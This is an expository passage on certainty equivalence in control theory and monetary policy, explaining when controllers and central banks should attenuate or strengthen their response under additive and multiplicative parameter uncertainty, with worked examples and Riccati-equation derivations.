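# Certainty equivalence under multiplicative uncertainty: should a learned controller act more cautiously than its point estimates suggest?

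## When a controller can ignore its uncertainty

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as an aircraft, a chemical plant or a national economy. A controller measures the state, the quantities that describe the system now, and sets a control input, a quantity it can change directly. To choose the input well, it needs a model with numbers that describe how the state changes without input and how strongly the input affects it. Engineers usually have to estimate these numbers from data. A learned controller's rule for choosing inputs comes from such data, through either an estimated model or direct training, and errors in the data carry over into the rule.

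A point estimate is the single best value for an unknown number, with no allowance for how far off it may be. Certainty equivalence means acting as if the point estimates were exactly true, and for a large and widely used class of problems it is provably the best policy. The proof fails when the uncertain numbers multiply the state or the input, and people often cite this failure as a reason for a controller to do less when it is unsure what its actions do. Whether it should, and how much less it should do, varies a good deal from one system to the next.

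### A system with one state

The smallest useful example has one state and one input, both single numbers:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

For example, x could be the lean of a pole that someone is trying to keep upright, u the push at its base and w the wind. The coefficient a determines how much of the current lean carries over to the next step, and the control coefficient b determines how strongly a push acts. The disturbance w is random, with mean zero and variance σ², and is independent across steps. The dynamics are linear because the state and the input are only multiplied by constants and added.

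Each step also has a cost, q x² + r u², where q weights the lean and r weights the effort of pushing. The cost is quadratic, so doubling the lean quadruples its contribution. Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost make a linear-quadratic problem, and the aim is to minimize the expected total cost.

The running example sets a = 1.1, b = 1 and q = r = 1. Without control, the lean grows by 10% a step. A linear controller sets u = −k x, where k is its gain. The next state is (1.1 − k) x + w, so any gain between 0.1 and 2.1 keeps the pole from falling over. Within that range, the only question is which gain minimizes the objective.

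### The theorem from the paint factory

The theorem came out of work in the early 1950s at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, where a team with military research funding was trying to plan production at a paint factory. The manager had to set output and inventory each month without knowing future demand. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, solving the problem in full required the whole probability distribution of demand, and the team had neither the data nor the computing power for that. Charles Holt and Herbert Simon suspected that if the costs were quadratic, the manager would need only a forecast of average demand. Simon proved this in 1956. The resulting rule took three hours to set up with a desk calculator and five minutes a month to apply, and the team calculated that it would have cut the factory's costs by 8.5% a year.

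Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave the result the form that economists cite. He defines a strategy as a rule that sets every later action as a function of the information available by then. Under his conditions, the best strategy's first action is the same as the one found by setting every uncertain element to its mean and optimising as if nothing were random.

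Certainty equivalence applies here only to the first action. Theil later illustrated this in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* with a planner who does not know how fast the population will grow. The planner puts in expected growth rates, solves the problem as if those rates were certain, and carries out the first year's decision. A year later, the planner knows more and repeats the calculation, treating the second year as the first.

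So the theorem lets a controller ignore the spread of future disturbances, but the controller still has to respond to disturbances once they have happened. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Lall, compares controllers on a randomly generated system with five states and two inputs over 30 steps. The optimal controller, which reacts to the state at every step, has an expected cost of 224.2. A controller that computes all its inputs at the start, assuming zero disturbances, and never updates them has an expected cost of 423.7, close to the 442.0 that results from doing nothing. An imaginary controller that knows every disturbance in advance has a cost of 137.6. Not knowing the disturbances in advance therefore adds 86.6 to the optimal controller's expected cost in this system, and no change to its rule would reduce that.

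### Why the noise drops out

The proof for one step takes a line of algebra. Suppose the controller sits at state x and pays r u² for its input plus p times the square of the next state. The expected square of the next state is

E[(a x + b u + w)²] = (a x + b u)² + σ²

The cross term vanishes because w has mean zero. What remains of the noise is its variance σ², and no choice of u can change it. Adding a constant to a cost moves the minimum up or down without moving it sideways, so the best u with noise is the best u without it:

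u = −[p a b / (r + p b²)] x

The variance appears nowhere in this formula. With p = 1 the gain in the running example is 0.55.

For a problem with many steps, p has to stand for everything the next state will cost later on. Lall finds it by working backwards from the end. Assume that the lowest expected cost from the next step onward has the form P x² plus a constant. Put P in place of p in the one-step problem, solve it, and the lowest expected cost from the present step onward turns out to have the same form, with a new P and a larger constant. In the one-state case the new P is

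P(new) = q + a² r P / (r + b² P)

This is the Riccati equation, whose solution gives both the optimal cost and the optimal gain. The noise adds P σ² to the constant at every step but does not appear in the equation for P. In the running example, starting from P = 1 at the last step, P takes the values 1.605, 1.746 and 1.769 and settles at about 1.774. The gain goes from 0.55 to 0.678 to 0.699 and settles at about 0.703. With that gain, roughly 40% of any lean remains at the next step, and the long-run average cost is 1.774 σ² per step. Stronger wind raises this cost but does not change the gain. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically on a similar system, with a = 0.9 and discounted future costs. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the gain stays the same and the constant in the cost increases.

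There is a second proof, which the course notes *ECSE 506* take from a 1970 textbook by Karl Åström, and it has a useful by-product. It splits the expected total cost of any controller whatever into two parts. The first does not depend on the controller. The second is a sum over the steps of

(r + b² P) (u + k x)²

with k the optimal gain. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when u = −k x at every step, which proves the theorem again. It also prices every departure from the optimal rule. In the running example the factor in front is 2.774, and a controller that halves its gain to 0.352 pays 44% more in the long run than one that keeps it at 0.703. When the only uncertainty is in w, timidity is pure waste.

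### What has to be true

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, state the theorem for a quadratic objective, linear dynamics and normally distributed disturbances. Normality is the least important of these assumptions. If the controller observes the state exactly and the disturbances are independent over time, the proof requires only that they have zero mean and finite variance. If they are correlated, as when a gust lasts for several steps, the controller has to use a forecast of future disturbances instead of zero, and normality makes that forecast easy to compute.

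The quadratic cost matters much more. Another set of course notes, *Certainty equivalence* (2024), considers a single decision in which the cost is the distance between the action and a random target, rather than the squared distance. Acting on the target's mean can then lead to an expected cost up to three times the optimum. In one example, the only actions are −1 and +1, and the target is nearly always −1 but very occasionally a huge positive number, so its mean is 0. Both actions are equally far from the mean, but the expected cost of +1 is almost three times that of −1.

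Whether a controller can ignore its uncertainty also depends on judging it by expected cost. Hansen and Sargent also study a decision maker who distrusts the assumed law of motion and wants protection against the worst case within some range, as in robust control. The size of the shocks then affects the decision maker's rule, even though the shocks are additive. A version of the two-step recipe still works, in which the decision maker optimises as before and then substitutes deliberately pessimistic forecasts.

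Hansen and Sargent point out that Simon's and Theil's decision maker also has no doubt about the model itself. This is the assumption that causes trouble for learned controllers. In the running example, it means knowing that a is 1.1 and b is 1, and being uncertain only about the wind.

### When the uncertainty is in the coefficients

Uncertainty about w is additive: its size does not depend on the state or the input. Uncertainty about a or b is multiplicative, because the unknown number multiplies something, and its effect grows with whatever it multiplies. Let b be random with mean b̄ and variance Var(b), independent of the wind. The line of algebra that carried the proof becomes

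E[(a x + b u + w)²] = (a x + b̄ u)² + Var(b) u² + σ²

The middle term contains u, so the controller can now reduce the spread of outcomes by choosing a smaller input. The proof fails here because the noise no longer contributes a constant. In a single decision, the new term has exactly the same effect as a larger penalty on effort, and it moves the best input towards zero. The economist William Brainard published this result in 1967.

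Uncertainty about a, however, can justify a stronger response. The variance of a adds Var(a) x², which the present input cannot change. Earlier inputs could have changed it because they helped determine x, so the controller has a reason to keep the state small, which may take a larger input. Bernanke (2007) mentions an example in *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*. When a central bank does not know how persistent inflation is (persistence corresponds to a in the running example), the best response to a shock tends to be stronger than it would be under certainty.

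Replacing uncertain coefficients by their means is still common and often sensible, but the theorem does not cover it. Bar-Shalom (1977), in *Effect of Uncertainties on the Control Performance of Linear Systems*, calls it a heuristic use of certainty equivalence.

### Redrawn or fixed

Bar-Shalom also distinguishes two kinds of uncertain coefficient. The coefficient b may take a new random value at every step, as when a tyre's grip changes with each patch of road, or it may have a fixed but unknown value, like the strength of a motor with no data sheet. The two systems would behave quite differently, even if a designer gave b the same mean and variance in both.

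Suppose b is either 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, so that its mean is 1, and the controller uses the certainty-equivalent gain of 0.703. Each step multiplies the lean by about 1.03 if b is 0.1 and by about −0.24 if b is 1.9. If b is redrawn independently at every step, the expected squared lean falls to about 56% of its previous value each step, ignoring wind. If b is fixed for each pole, half of the poles have b = 0.1, and their lean grows by about 3% a step until they fall.

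A controller can learn a fixed coefficient b. If it knows a and observes the next state, it can subtract a x and divide by u to get b plus an error of w/u. Larger inputs make this error smaller, so a controller may have reason to use a larger input partly to learn b, which control theorists call probing. Probing has no such benefit when the coefficient changes at every step, at least once its distribution is known, because past values don't help predict future ones.

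Bar-Shalom's method allows for the uncertainty in the coefficients but never updates it as data come in. The method is optimal for redrawn coefficients and second-best for fixed ones, and he thought real economies probably lay in between. He tried it on two small macroeconomic models with government spending as the control input. In the first, with three states, allowing for the uncertainty lowered the first period's input by about 1%. In the second, with eleven states, it raised the input by about 0.13%.

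### Two meanings of caution

"Caution" also has two meanings, which are easy to confuse in arguments about learned controllers. One is attenuation, which means using a smaller control input than certainty equivalence prescribes. In the running example, that is a gain below 0.703. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* defines caution similarly, as a smaller cumulative response. The other is restricted deployment, which leaves the control law unchanged but limits where, when or for how long it runs. An operator might keep the gain at 0.703 but switch the controller on only while the pole is nearly upright, or only for an hour at a time with someone standing by.

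Limits on how strongly to act and limits on when to act can be hard to tell apart in practice. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls how Alan Greenspan, as chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, kept persuading his colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. Jefferson counts this as an implicit use of Brainard's argument for attenuation, but it looks at least as much like a limit on when to act. The difference matters because the term Var(b) u² bears only on the size of the input. The failure of certainty equivalence is therefore not a reason to restrict a controller's running time, though an operator may have excellent other reasons to do so, such as suspecting that the system isn't linear.

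Jefferson describes a two-step routine for attenuation, in which one works out the best policy for a world without uncertainty and then adjusts it for the uncertainty at hand. Two numbers measure the adjustment in every case, from a single policy decision to a neural network. The first is the ratio of the best gain to the certainty-equivalent gain. A ratio below 1 means attenuation, and a ratio above 1 means that the controller should do more than its point estimates suggest. Where a policy has no single gain, the size of its actions has to stand in for it. The second number is the reduction in expected cost from replacing the certainty-equivalent gain with the best one.

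Both are necessary, because cost is flat near its minimum. In the running example with known coefficients, cutting the gain by a tenth raises the cost only 1% above the optimum, so a ratio of 0.9 may be correct but hardly worth applying. A large cost of uncertainty also doesn't imply a large saving from caution. In Bar-Shalom's three-state model, the uncertain coefficients appeared to raise the cost of control substantially, but the first decision changed by only about 1%.

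## One policy decision with an uncertain multiplier

The smallest problem in which certainty equivalence fails has one decision, one instrument and no later steps. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who wants to bring an outcome y, such as inflation or national income, to a target y*. The instrument u, such as an interest rate or a spending programme, acts through

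y = b u + e

where e is everything else that affects y. Economists call the control coefficient b a multiplier. The policymaker does not know its value but can assign probabilities to the possibilities, with mean b̄ and variance Var(b), and wants the expected squared miss to be as small as possible.

### How much of the gap to close

Suppose for now that the policymaker knows e. With u = 0, the outcome would fall short of the target by the gap g = y* − e. With any other u, the expected squared miss is

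E[(y − y*)²] = (b̄ u − g)² + Var(b) u²

The first term, the square of the average miss, is zero at u = g/b̄, the certainty-equivalent choice. The second is the term that broke the proof for the pole, and it is zero only if the policymaker does nothing. The best u lies between the two. Setting the derivative to zero gives b̄(b̄ u − g) + Var(b) u = 0, and so

u = (g / b̄) / (1 + v), with v = Var(b) / b̄²

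The square root of v is the standard deviation of b divided by its mean, so v measures how uncertain the effect is relative to its size.

Suppose a central bank wants to raise inflation by one percentage point. Its economists estimate that each one-point cut in the interest rate raises inflation by half a point, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, so v = 0.25. Certainty equivalence calls for a cut of 2 points. The best cut is 1.6 points, which raises inflation by only 0.8 points on average, because cutting the other 0.4 points would increase the variance of inflation by more than it would reduce the squared average miss.

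Let s be the share of the gap that the policy closes on average. Losses here and in the table are fractions of the loss from doing nothing. The expected loss is (1 − s)² + v s². Certainty equivalence sets s = 1 and has an expected loss of v. The best policy sets s = 1/(1 + v) and has an expected loss of v/(1 + v). Attenuation therefore reduces the expected loss by v²/(1 + v).

| v | Standard deviation of b, relative to its mean | Share of the gap to close | Loss under certainty equivalence | Loss under the best policy | Saving |
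|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 200% | 20% | 4.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 |

When v is small, attenuation is correct but barely reduces the loss. If estimation error is the only source of uncertainty, an estimate ten times its standard error gives v = 0.01, and ignoring that uncertainty adds about a ten-thousandth of the original loss. The benefit of attenuation is roughly proportional to the square of v, which is also why small estimation errors matter so little to many learned controllers. An estimate that barely passes the usual test of statistical significance, at about twice its standard error, gives v = 0.25. Even then, certainty equivalence removes 75% of the loss, and attenuation raises that to 80%.

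A policymaker can also be too cautious. Suppose v is 0.25 but the bank believes the multiplier's standard deviation is twice its true value, and so equal to the mean. The bank then closes only half the gap and loses 0.31, more than the 0.25 it would have lost by ignoring the uncertainty.

Above v = 1, certainty equivalence is worse than inaction. For example, suppose an instrument has no effect four times out of five and five times its average effect otherwise, so that b is either 0 or 5 and v = 4. The certainty-equivalent policymaker sets u = g. Four times out of five, nothing happens and the squared miss is the same as under inaction. One time in five, the outcome overshoots the target by four times the original gap, so the squared miss is 16 times as large. On average, the squared miss is four times what it would be under inaction. The best policy sets u = g/5, which hits the target exactly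 when the instrument works. It still achieves nothing four times out of five, so 80% of the original loss remains.

In every row of the table, some action is better than doing nothing. As long as the multiplier's mean is not zero, any policy that closes between zero and 2/(1 + v) of the gap on average beats inaction. At v = 4, that range is zero to 40%.

### When the multiplier and the shock are related

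If e is uncertain too but unrelated to b, little changes. The gap g becomes the average gap, and the variance of e adds the same amount to the loss of every policy, as the wind did for the pole. If b and e are correlated, however, the loss contains a further term, 2 Cov(b, e) u, and the best policy becomes

u = [b̄ g − Cov(b, e)] / [b̄² + Var(b)]

Suppose b̄ and g are both positive. A negative covariance means that the instrument tends to be strong when e is low, which is when the outcome would otherwise be furthest below target. The two errors then partly cancel, so the policy works as a hedge. With v = 0.25, a standard deviation of e equal to the gap and a correlation of −0.8, the best u is 12% larger than certainty equivalence prescribes. With a correlation of +0.8, it is less than half of what certainty equivalence prescribes. The covariance can also justify acting when the average gap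 is zero.

Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, point to a common source of such correlations. Interest rates and shocks to spending both affect inflation by changing demand, and the slope of the Phillips curve, which measures how strongly inflation responds to demand, scales both effects. If that slope is the only unknown in their equations, the covariance exactly cancels the case for attenuation. An interest rate that fully offsets the shock to demand leaves nothing for the slope to multiply, so the full response is right whatever the slope is. Doubt about how strongly interest rates affect demand still calls for attenuation. How far a central bank should cut rates therefore depends on which of these effects it is unsure about.

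### Several uncertain instruments

A policymaker with one target needs only one instrument if the multipliers are known. Brainard showed that when the multipliers are uncertain, it is generally better to use all the available instruments, because diversifying across them reduces risk, just as it does with risky shares.

Suppose a government can use spending or interest rates, each with v = 1, and the errors in the two multipliers are independent. With either instrument alone, it should close half the gap, and half the loss remains. With both, it should use each one less but do more overall, closing a third of the gap with each and two thirds in total. A third of the loss then remains.

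An instrument with a very uncertain effect is worth using even alongside a more predictable one. If the first instrument has v = 0.25 and the second has v = 1, the best plan closes 67% of the gap with the first and 17% with the second. Adding the second instrument reduces the remaining loss from 0.20 to 0.17. These gains depend on the errors in the two multipliers being at least partly independent. If the same misjudgement about the economy affects both multipliers equally, two equally uncertain instruments are no better than one.

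### What central banks took from it

Brainard's result reached central bankers largely through Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s. Jefferson quotes Blinder's recollection that the result was never far from his mind in that job, and his view that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate". Blinder's approach was to calculate the change in policy needed to get it right and then do less. By 1999, Bank of England staff were studying whether doubt about economic relationships could justify a slower or smoother response to shocks, according to the Bank's *Monetary policy and uncertainty*. Dupraz and colleagues cite a later version of the idea from Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB), who said in March 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

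Brainard's formula concerns the size of a single decision, not how gradually to carry it out. The central bank in the example could make its whole 1.6-point cut at once. The case for gradual steps needs a further argument, which *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* supplies by extending the problem to many periods, where gradual adjustment is optimal.

The effect of attenuation also depends on which setting counts as u = 0, the one whose effects the bank knows best. If zero means leaving the interest rate where it is, attenuation means small changes. Dupraz and colleagues instead measure the real interest rate from its long-run normal level, so uncertainty moves policy towards that level. A bank whose real rate is far above normal would then have a reason to cut it faster.

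Recent speeches often conflate these ideas. Lane (2025), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, explained that the bank had raised rates rapidly from July 2022 to September 2023 but cut them gradually from June 2024 because it was unsure how quickly inflation would fall. That may have been sensible, but Brainard's formula concerns doubt about the effect of a rate cut, not about where inflation is heading. As in Bernanke's example, doubt about how persistent inflation is would favour a stronger response.

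In May 2026, the governor of the Reserve Bank of India listed Brainard's attenuation among the principles built into monetary policy frameworks and described it as essentially gradualism (Malhotra, 2026, *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty*). But his practical case for patience rests on temporary price shocks. Food makes up roughly 40% of India's consumer price basket, and a bad monsoon can push prices up for a few months. Tightening against a temporary shock reduces output for no benefit, so the bank generally waits to see whether a price rise spreads to wages and transport costs. This argument is about e and when to act. Malhotra gives no value for v, so we can't tell whether the principle means closing 99% of the gap or half of it.

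A policymaker can favor a large rate cut and still want policy to stay tight, as a disagreement at the Bank of England shows. In February 2025 its rate-setting committee voted 7–2 to cut by a quarter of a point, to 4.5%, and promised a "gradual and careful" approach. Catherine Mann voted for a half-point cut, which she called activist, but also argued that policy would need to remain restrictive. According to investingLive, a financial news site, the accounts of an ECB meeting in early 2025 include the argument that prudence under uncertainty need not mean changing rates gradually.

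In *Monetary policymaking under uncertainty*, Bank of England staff Haberis, Harrison and colleagues (2025) consider the theory too simplified to apply directly. For each decision, they suggest considering the forecast, the latest news and what a policy rule would prescribe, rather than applying a single formula.

### Planning for the worst case

Brainard's policymaker averages over the possible multipliers. A policymaker who doesn't trust any set of probabilities may prefer robust control. Dupraz and colleagues report that economists who have applied robust control to monetary policy usually find that uncertainty calls for a stronger response.

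Suppose, for example, that the multiplier is exactly 1, the gap lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the loss is the squared miss plus u², where u is the instrument setting. A policymaker who plans for the average gap of 1 sets u = 0.5. The loss is then largest if the gap is 1.5. Planning for that gap instead, which is Hansen and Sargent's recipe of a pessimistic forecast, raises u to 0.75. This lowers the worst loss by 10%, from 1.25 to 1.125, but raises the average loss by 17% if gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely.

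Marc Giannoni reached a similar result for central banks in 2002. His policymaker fears what will happen to output and inflation if the interest rate drifts from the natural rate, the rate that would keep the economy stable. The policymaker therefore has reason to follow the natural rate more closely, which means moving interest rates more.

Gadi Barlevy replied in 2011 that the boldness comes from the problems economists chose, not from worst-case planning itself. Brainard's problem supports him, because worst-case planning there can be slightly bolder or far more cautious than averaging, depending on the range of b. If b can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst-case policymaker sets u = g, as certainty equivalence would, while one who treats every value in that range as equally likely sets u = 0.92g. If the range is instead −0.5 to 2.5, the worst-case policymaker does nothing, because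 the instrument might now make things worse, while the averaging policymaker still sets u = 0.57g.

*Robustness* (Pill, 2026), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, considers a policymaker with two rival models of inflation, and compares averaging over the models with guarding against the worst case. Among the efficient policy rules, a lower loss in one model means a higher loss in the other. If this trade-off is smooth and convex, some pair of probabilities for the models would always lead an averaging policymaker to choose the worst-case rule, so the dispute is about how seriously to take each model. If the trade-off is less regular, a small change in the probabilities can change the best rule abruptly, and small adjustments to the usual policy will miss the better one.

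Pill supported holding the Bank's rate at 3.75% in March 2026, after war in the Gulf had pushed up energy prices. He thought the resulting inflation might last long enough to justify "caution", which in context means being slow to lower rates. That is close to the opposite of attenuation, since it maintains downward pressure on inflation. He also insisted that uncertainty "cannot be an excuse for inaction".

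In *Uncertainty and Robust Monetary Policy*, New York Fed president Williams (2025) borrows an engineering term and asks how much "fault tolerance" each model has, meaning how quickly outcomes get worse as policy moves away from that model's best setting. If both models are tolerant, a compromise between their best settings does little harm. If one is intolerant, policy should lean towards that model's best setting. Whether this means doing more or less depends on which mistake does more harm.

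In 2008, the more harmful mistake was doing too little. As Jefferson recounts, the Fed began cutting rates in September 2007, varied the size of its cuts, and paused by June 2008 because inflation was well above 2% and rising. When the crisis broke that September, it cut rates effectively to zero. Policymakers knew they might soon have no room for further cuts, so they could not count on making up later for a weak early response.

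### When people expect a weak response

In Brainard's problem, the policymaker's caution does not change how the economy behaves. In real economies, people forecast what the central bank will do, and Dupraz and colleagues show that this can defeat the purpose of attenuation.

In their simplest model, inflation equals expected inflation, plus a shock, minus an uncertain multiplier times the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. The bank wants only to keep inflation at its target. Once people's expectations are fixed, this is Brainard's problem, and the bank multiplies the certainty-equivalent response by 1/(1 + v).

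As before, each point off the real rate adds half a point to inflation on average, and v is 0.25. A fall in demand is about to pull inflation one point below target. The bank plans to close 80% of the gap by cutting the real rate by 1.6 points, which would leave inflation 0.2 points too low. If people have seen the shock coming, they can work this out and will expect inflation to be 0.2 points below target. Firms set their prices accordingly, so the gap the bank faces grows to 1.2 points. Closing 80% of that takes a cut of 1.92 points and leaves inflation 0.24 points too low. People lower their expectations again, and the bank cuts a little more. The process settles with inflation 0.25 points below target and a cut of 2 points.

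The bank has made the same two-point cut it would have made from the start under certainty equivalence. It has taken on all the uncertainty it wanted to avoid, and inflation is still off target. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias.

In their equations, attenuation divides the loss from certainty equivalence by 1 + v if the shock is a surprise, as in Brainard's problem, but multiplies it by 1 + v if people foresee the shock. In the example, the loss is 0.25 under certainty equivalence, 0.20 under attenuation with a surprise shock and 0.31 under attenuation with a foreseen shock. Shocks are usually partly foreseeable and partly a surprise. By these equations, attenuation raises the overall loss when the foreseeable part makes up more than 1/(2 + v) of their variance, which is 44% here.

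How soon the bank has to make up for a cautious cut depends on how people form expectations. If news spreads slowly, the bank can cut less at first but has to catch up later, eventually cutting as far as if it had never held back. The bank is under pressure to cut further right away if prices depend on expected future inflation. Lower expected inflation also raises the real rate, so the bank may have to cut the nominal rate (the one it announces) further than if it had ignored the uncertainty. The nominal rate could then reach its floor near zero, leaving the bank to use less familiar tools, such as large bond purchases, whose effects are even less certain.

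In Dupraz and colleagues' model, the best policy still attenuates the response to surprises, as Brainard advised. The bank's mistake is to also attenuate its response to shocks that everyone can see coming, which it can avoid by committing in advance to offset those shocks in full. If it cannot commit credibly, society does better to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, unless every shock is a surprise.

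The argument relies on strong assumptions about the public. In the model, people know the true multiplier, which the bank does not, and correctly predict how the bank's caution will affect inflation. If few people follow the central bank that closely, the bias is weaker. It is also small when v is small. At v = 0.01, attenuating the response to a foreseen shock raises the loss by only 1%. The objection applies only to systems that anticipate their controller, so it does not apply to a pole.

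Central bankers have worried about the same feedback in recent speeches, usually without mentioning Brainard. Williams says that policy should respond more strongly to inflation when long-run expectations might move away from the target, because mistakes do the most harm then. Jefferson (2026), in *Navigating economic shocks*, also bases the strength of the response on this risk. He thinks it may be prudent to prioritize the risks to output and employment if expectations stay anchored and inflationary pressures do not intensify.

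Schnabel (2025), in *Keeping a steady hand in an unsteady world*, warns that the anchoring of expectations depends partly on the central bank's own actions. A bank that fails to respond to price shocks may convince people that it isn't committed to its target, and so lose the tolerance for small misses it was relying on. She nevertheless argued in May 2025 for leaving ECB rates roughly where they were. Falling energy prices and a stronger euro were likely to lower inflation in the short run, while public spending and tariffs threatened to raise it later. Households' expectations for inflation a year ahead had already risen from 2.4% in September 2024 to 2.9% in March 2025. Schnabel saw holding rates steady as insurance against a range of outcomes, which meant resisting further cuts.

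The commentary site BasisPoint Insight, in *Hasn’t Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026), used the French paper to criticize Malhotra's speech, arguing that markets may interpret visible caution as a willingness to tolerate inflation. Malhotra had said that his bank told the public which conditions would make it tighten. This partly answers the criticism, because a credible promise of that sort is close to the remedy that Dupraz and colleagues recommend. But in the same speech he advised central banks to avoid firm commitments about the future path of policy.

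## Steering a system whose coefficients are redrawn at every step

Brainard's policymaker decides once, but a controller that keeps a pole upright acts at every step, and any lean it fails to remove carries over to the next. If the coefficients on the lean and the input are both uncertain, the controller has to weigh the risk of a large input against the risk of a large lean.

Suppose both coefficients take new random values at every step, independently of each other, of the wind and of all earlier values. From here on, a and b stand for their means. The controller knows these means and the variances Var(a) and Var(b), so it has no reason to probe. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, credit the economist Gregory Chow with advocating this kind of model for economies, where the randomness represents unpredictable changes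 in key multipliers.

### How the variances enter the Riccati equation

The derivation works backwards from the end, as it did with known coefficients. Let P x² plus a constant be the lowest expected cost from the next step onward. A controller at state x that chooses input u then faces an expected cost of

q x² + r u² + P [(a x + b u)² + Var(a) x² + Var(b) u² + σ²]

Collecting the terms in x² and u² gives

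[q + P Var(a)] x² + [r + P Var(b)] u² + P (a x + b u)² + P σ²

This is the ordinary problem with known coefficients and two heavier weights. Uncertainty about a adds P Var(a) to the weight on the state, and uncertainty about b adds P Var(b) to the weight on effort. The old formulas apply with the new weights, so the best input is u = −k x, with

k = P a b / [r + P Var(b) + b² P]

and the Riccati equation becomes

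P(new) = q + P Var(a) + a² P [r + P Var(b)] / [r + P Var(b) + b² P]

The wind still adds only P σ² to the constant, so its strength still has no effect on the gain.

Control theorists reached this result in stages. Wonham (1967), in *Optimal Stationary Control of a Linear System with State-Dependent Noise*, derived the modified Riccati equation for noise that grows with the state. Kleinman (1969), in *Optimal stationary control of linear systems with control-dependent noise*, did the same for noise that grows with the input, and Haussmann (1971), in *Optimal Stationary Control with State and Control Dependent Noise*, combined the two. Chow and Masanao Aoki worked out discrete-time versions for economic planning.

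The equation is still in use. In *Model-free stochastic linear quadratic control for discrete-time systems*, Guo, Jiang and Zhang (2025) start from its matrix form and show how to compute the best gain from recorded states and inputs without first estimating the coefficients. They tested the method on a power inverter.

### Which way to adjust the gain

Multiplying q and r by the same number changes the cost of every policy in proportion and leaves the best gain where it was. With known coefficients, the gain therefore depends on the weights only through the ratio q/r, and it rises with that ratio. Uncertainty changes the ratio to

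[q + P Var(a)] / [r + P Var(b)]

which is smaller than q/r exactly when

Var(b) / Var(a) > r / q

Attenuation is right only when this inequality holds. If it is reversed, the controller should act more strongly than its point estimates suggest. The inequality does not contain P, so a designer can tell which way to adjust without solving the Riccati equation.

In the running example q equals r, so the controller should act less strongly if b has the larger variance and more strongly if a has the larger variance. The costs below are long-run averages per step, in units of σ².

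| Var(a) | Var(b) | Best gain | Ratio to certainty-equivalent gain | Cost with the certainty-equivalent gain | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.703 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.633 | 0.90 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.784 | 1.11 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.703 | 1.00 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.476 | 0.68 | 4.30 | 3.19 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.347 | 0.49 | no limit | 5.83 |

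When both variances are 0.25, the adjustments cancel, so a controller that ignores the uncertainty still has the optimal gain. The uncertainty nevertheless raises the cost of control by 80%.

With a variance of 0.25 in b alone, the gain falls by 10%, whereas Brainard's formula would have cut it by 20%. The difference is partly because the original penalty on effort already holds the gain down. The rest comes from P, which rises from 1.77 to 2.05 because the pole will be harder to control later, so removing the lean now is more urgent. If P had stayed at 1.77, the gain would have fallen to 0.606 instead of 0.633.

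Adjusting the gain helps little in these milder cases. Keeping the certainty-equivalent gain of 0.703 raises the loss 1.2% above the optimum when only b varies, with variance 0.25, and 1.5% when only a varies, with the same variance. The increase is 35% at Var(b) = 1. At Var(b) = 2, the expected squared lean grows by 15% a step under the certainty-equivalent gain but stays bounded under a gain half that size.

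### Why uncertainty about the state calls for more

*Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) explains the case for a stronger response with a small model of government spending. The state is the difference between national income and its target, and the input is extra government spending. People spend a fraction β of their income, and each period output moves a fraction η of the way towards total demand. This gives a = 1 − η + ηβ and b = η.

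If spending has a cost (r > 0), a government that knows the coefficients leaves part of the income gap open, because closing the rest would cost more than it is worth. If a is uncertain, a smaller gap next period also reduces uncertainty in the period after, which makes it worth spending more.

The argument needs at least two periods and a positive r. In the running example with Var(a) = 0.25, the gain for the last decision is 0.55, the same as with a known a, because the leftover lean can't affect any later step. One step earlier, the gain is 0.715, compared with 0.678 for a known a. If r were zero, certainty equivalence would already remove the whole expected lean, leaving nothing more to do. Shupp worked through the two-period case, and Tesfatsion (1978), in *Parameter-Sensitivity Study for a Linear-Quadratic Control Problem with Random State Coefficients*, proved the result for any finite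 number of periods.

Following Brainard, economists had tended to attribute any strengthening of the policy response to correlations between the coefficients. Shupp argued that an uncertain state coefficient strengthens the response even when the coefficients are uncorrelated.

He also simulated a model with two equations, two instruments and twelve periods. With no uncertainty, the first-period settings of the two instruments were 31.8 and 15.9. Uncertain state coefficients raised the first instrument's setting to 34.3 or 35.1, depending on which coefficients were uncertain. Uncertainty about the effects of both instruments lowered the settings to 26.9 and 13.5, and all the uncertainties together gave 29.5 and 14.8. When only the first instrument had uncertain effects, policy shifted towards the second, with settings of 23.1 and 25.0.

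### When the cheapest input is not zero

So far, the input with the lowest penalty, zero, has also had the most predictable effect. In Shupp's second model, of wage controls, the two inputs differ. The state x is price inflation, and the input u is the amount by which wage growth exceeds productivity growth. Next period's inflation is a x + b u, with a = 0.77 and b = 0.23. The government wants low inflation but also dislikes letting wages fall behind prices, so its loss function penalizes the difference between u and x. Expanding that penalty produces a cross term, −s x u, alongside the usual squares.

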